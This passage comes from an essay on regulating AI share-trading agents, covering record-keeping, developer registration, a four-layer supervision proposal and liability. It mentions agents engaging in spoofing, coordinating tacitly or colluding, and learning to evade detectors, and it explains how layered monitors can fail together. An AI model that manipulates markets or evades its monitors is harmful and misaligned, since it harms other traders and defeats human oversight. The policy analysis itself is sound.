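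This test shows which input mattered, but not what a person at the firm intended or whether the agent had a purpose in the legal sense. It also requires access to the exact model, because even a routine update can change the outcome, as Han's lending experiment showed. Neither the customer nor the broker can normally preserve a model that runs on the provider's computers. A duty to keep records would therefore have to cover the provider, or at least require the provider to keep old versions available for investigations.

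### Registering developers

The developer often knows most about how an agent turns a mandate into orders, but in the Robinhood example the developer may have no direct duty to a market regulator. Requiring developers to register could create that duty. A registered developer might have to test its agent for spoofing and self-matches, report serious faults, and tell brokers about important changes. A regulator could then act against the company that wrote the software instead of pursuing each of thousands of customers.

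Deciding who counts as a developer would be difficult. A company that sells a share-trading agent would clearly count, but a customer can also turn a general chatbot into a trading agent by connecting it to a broker and typing "grow this account". If registration covered the chatbot's provider, it might have to cover every provider whose model can use a broker's tools. If it didn't, developers could avoid registering by selling a general assistant and publishing the trading instructions separately.

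Open-source software such as OpenClaw is even harder to regulate, because users can modify the code without telling its developers. A regulator could make registration a condition for connecting to a broker, much as India requires retail algorithms to go through a broker's interface. That would work for share trading but not for agents that trade from a crypto wallet without a broker.

### Supervision in layers

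*The Agentic Regulator*, which Byrd co-wrote, proposes four layers of supervision. A module beside each model checks its behaviour. A system at the firm collects the modules' reports and enforces the firm's policies. The regulator's own agents look for collusion and other dangerous patterns across the sector. Finally, independent auditors examine the system.

In the spoofing example, the first layer might identify the large bid and the sale as a suspicious sequence and block the next such sequence. If it missed the pattern, the second layer might detect it across many customers' agents at the same broker. The regulator's agents could compare brokers, and auditors could test whether the other layers detect deliberately inserted spoofing cycles.

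The regulator's layer addresses a problem that identifiers, permissions and logs do not. When many firms' agents sell at once, no firm can work out the total from its own records, but the regulator could add up the sales in time to act. Tacit coordination would be harder to detect, because the regulator would need to estimate how much the agents would have traded if they had been competing.

The four layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. If they all rely on detectors trained on similar examples, an agent that has learned to evade one may evade the others too. The proposal also suits a bank better than a private customer, whose agent may run on a laptop with no firm to supervise it. The broker could host the first two layers, but it would then be supervising an agent that Robinhood's terms describe as outside the broker's control. Extra supervisors could also make responsibility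 less clear, since a firm whose agent did harm could say that neither the regulator's agent nor the auditor had objected.

### Whether existing rules are enough

The first argument for leaving the rules alone is that customers choose whether to use an agent, and can limit its money or disconnect it. Sophie Gerber, who runs the Australian regulatory reporting company TRAction, told Adoni that someone who gives an agent permission is responsible "as though you did it yourself". Brokers must already check orders and look for manipulation, and the EU's rules for algorithmic trading may apply where an agent chooses the price, quantity or timing. Nauman Anees, whose brokerage ThinkMarkets offers connections for outside agents, doubts that regulators could implement or enforce special rules for AI. Trading through Robinhood's agentic accounts has also been too small so far to threaten the wider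 market.

This is mostly convincing for ordinary losses. If an agent buys a share within its mandate and the price falls, there is no obvious reason for the broker to pay. It would be strange to let customers keep the profits from an agent's trades but disown the losses, and some would surely respond by giving their agents riskier mandates.

The argument is weaker where the rules assume that a person is present. Much investor protection consists of showing people a price, warning or disclosure before they trade. The employee terms state that a customer who enables autonomous trading may not see this information, even where the law requires the broker to display it, and Robinhood disclaims liability for that as far as the law allows. Giving the agent the same warning doesn't obviously serve the purpose, because the person whose money is at risk still hasn't read it.

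The case for holding the customer responsible is also weaker when the harm is to other traders. A customer with $5,000 may be unable to pay for the damage and is unlikely to recognise spoofing in time to prevent it. If 200,000 customers each spent ten minutes a day checking their agents' orders, that would take more than 33,000 hours a day, and many of them still wouldn't know what to look for. The broker could run one detector over all the accounts, and a developer could fix a fault once for every user. Aristidou expects responsibility to move towards whoever has the capability and control to prevent the harm.

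If brokers had to pay for every harmful trade, they would pass some of the cost on to customers and might stop offering agents. A narrower duty would make them liable only when they failed to run reasonable checks, which is close to what American law already requires. New law would then be needed mainly for developers, model providers, and agents that trade from a wallet without a broker.
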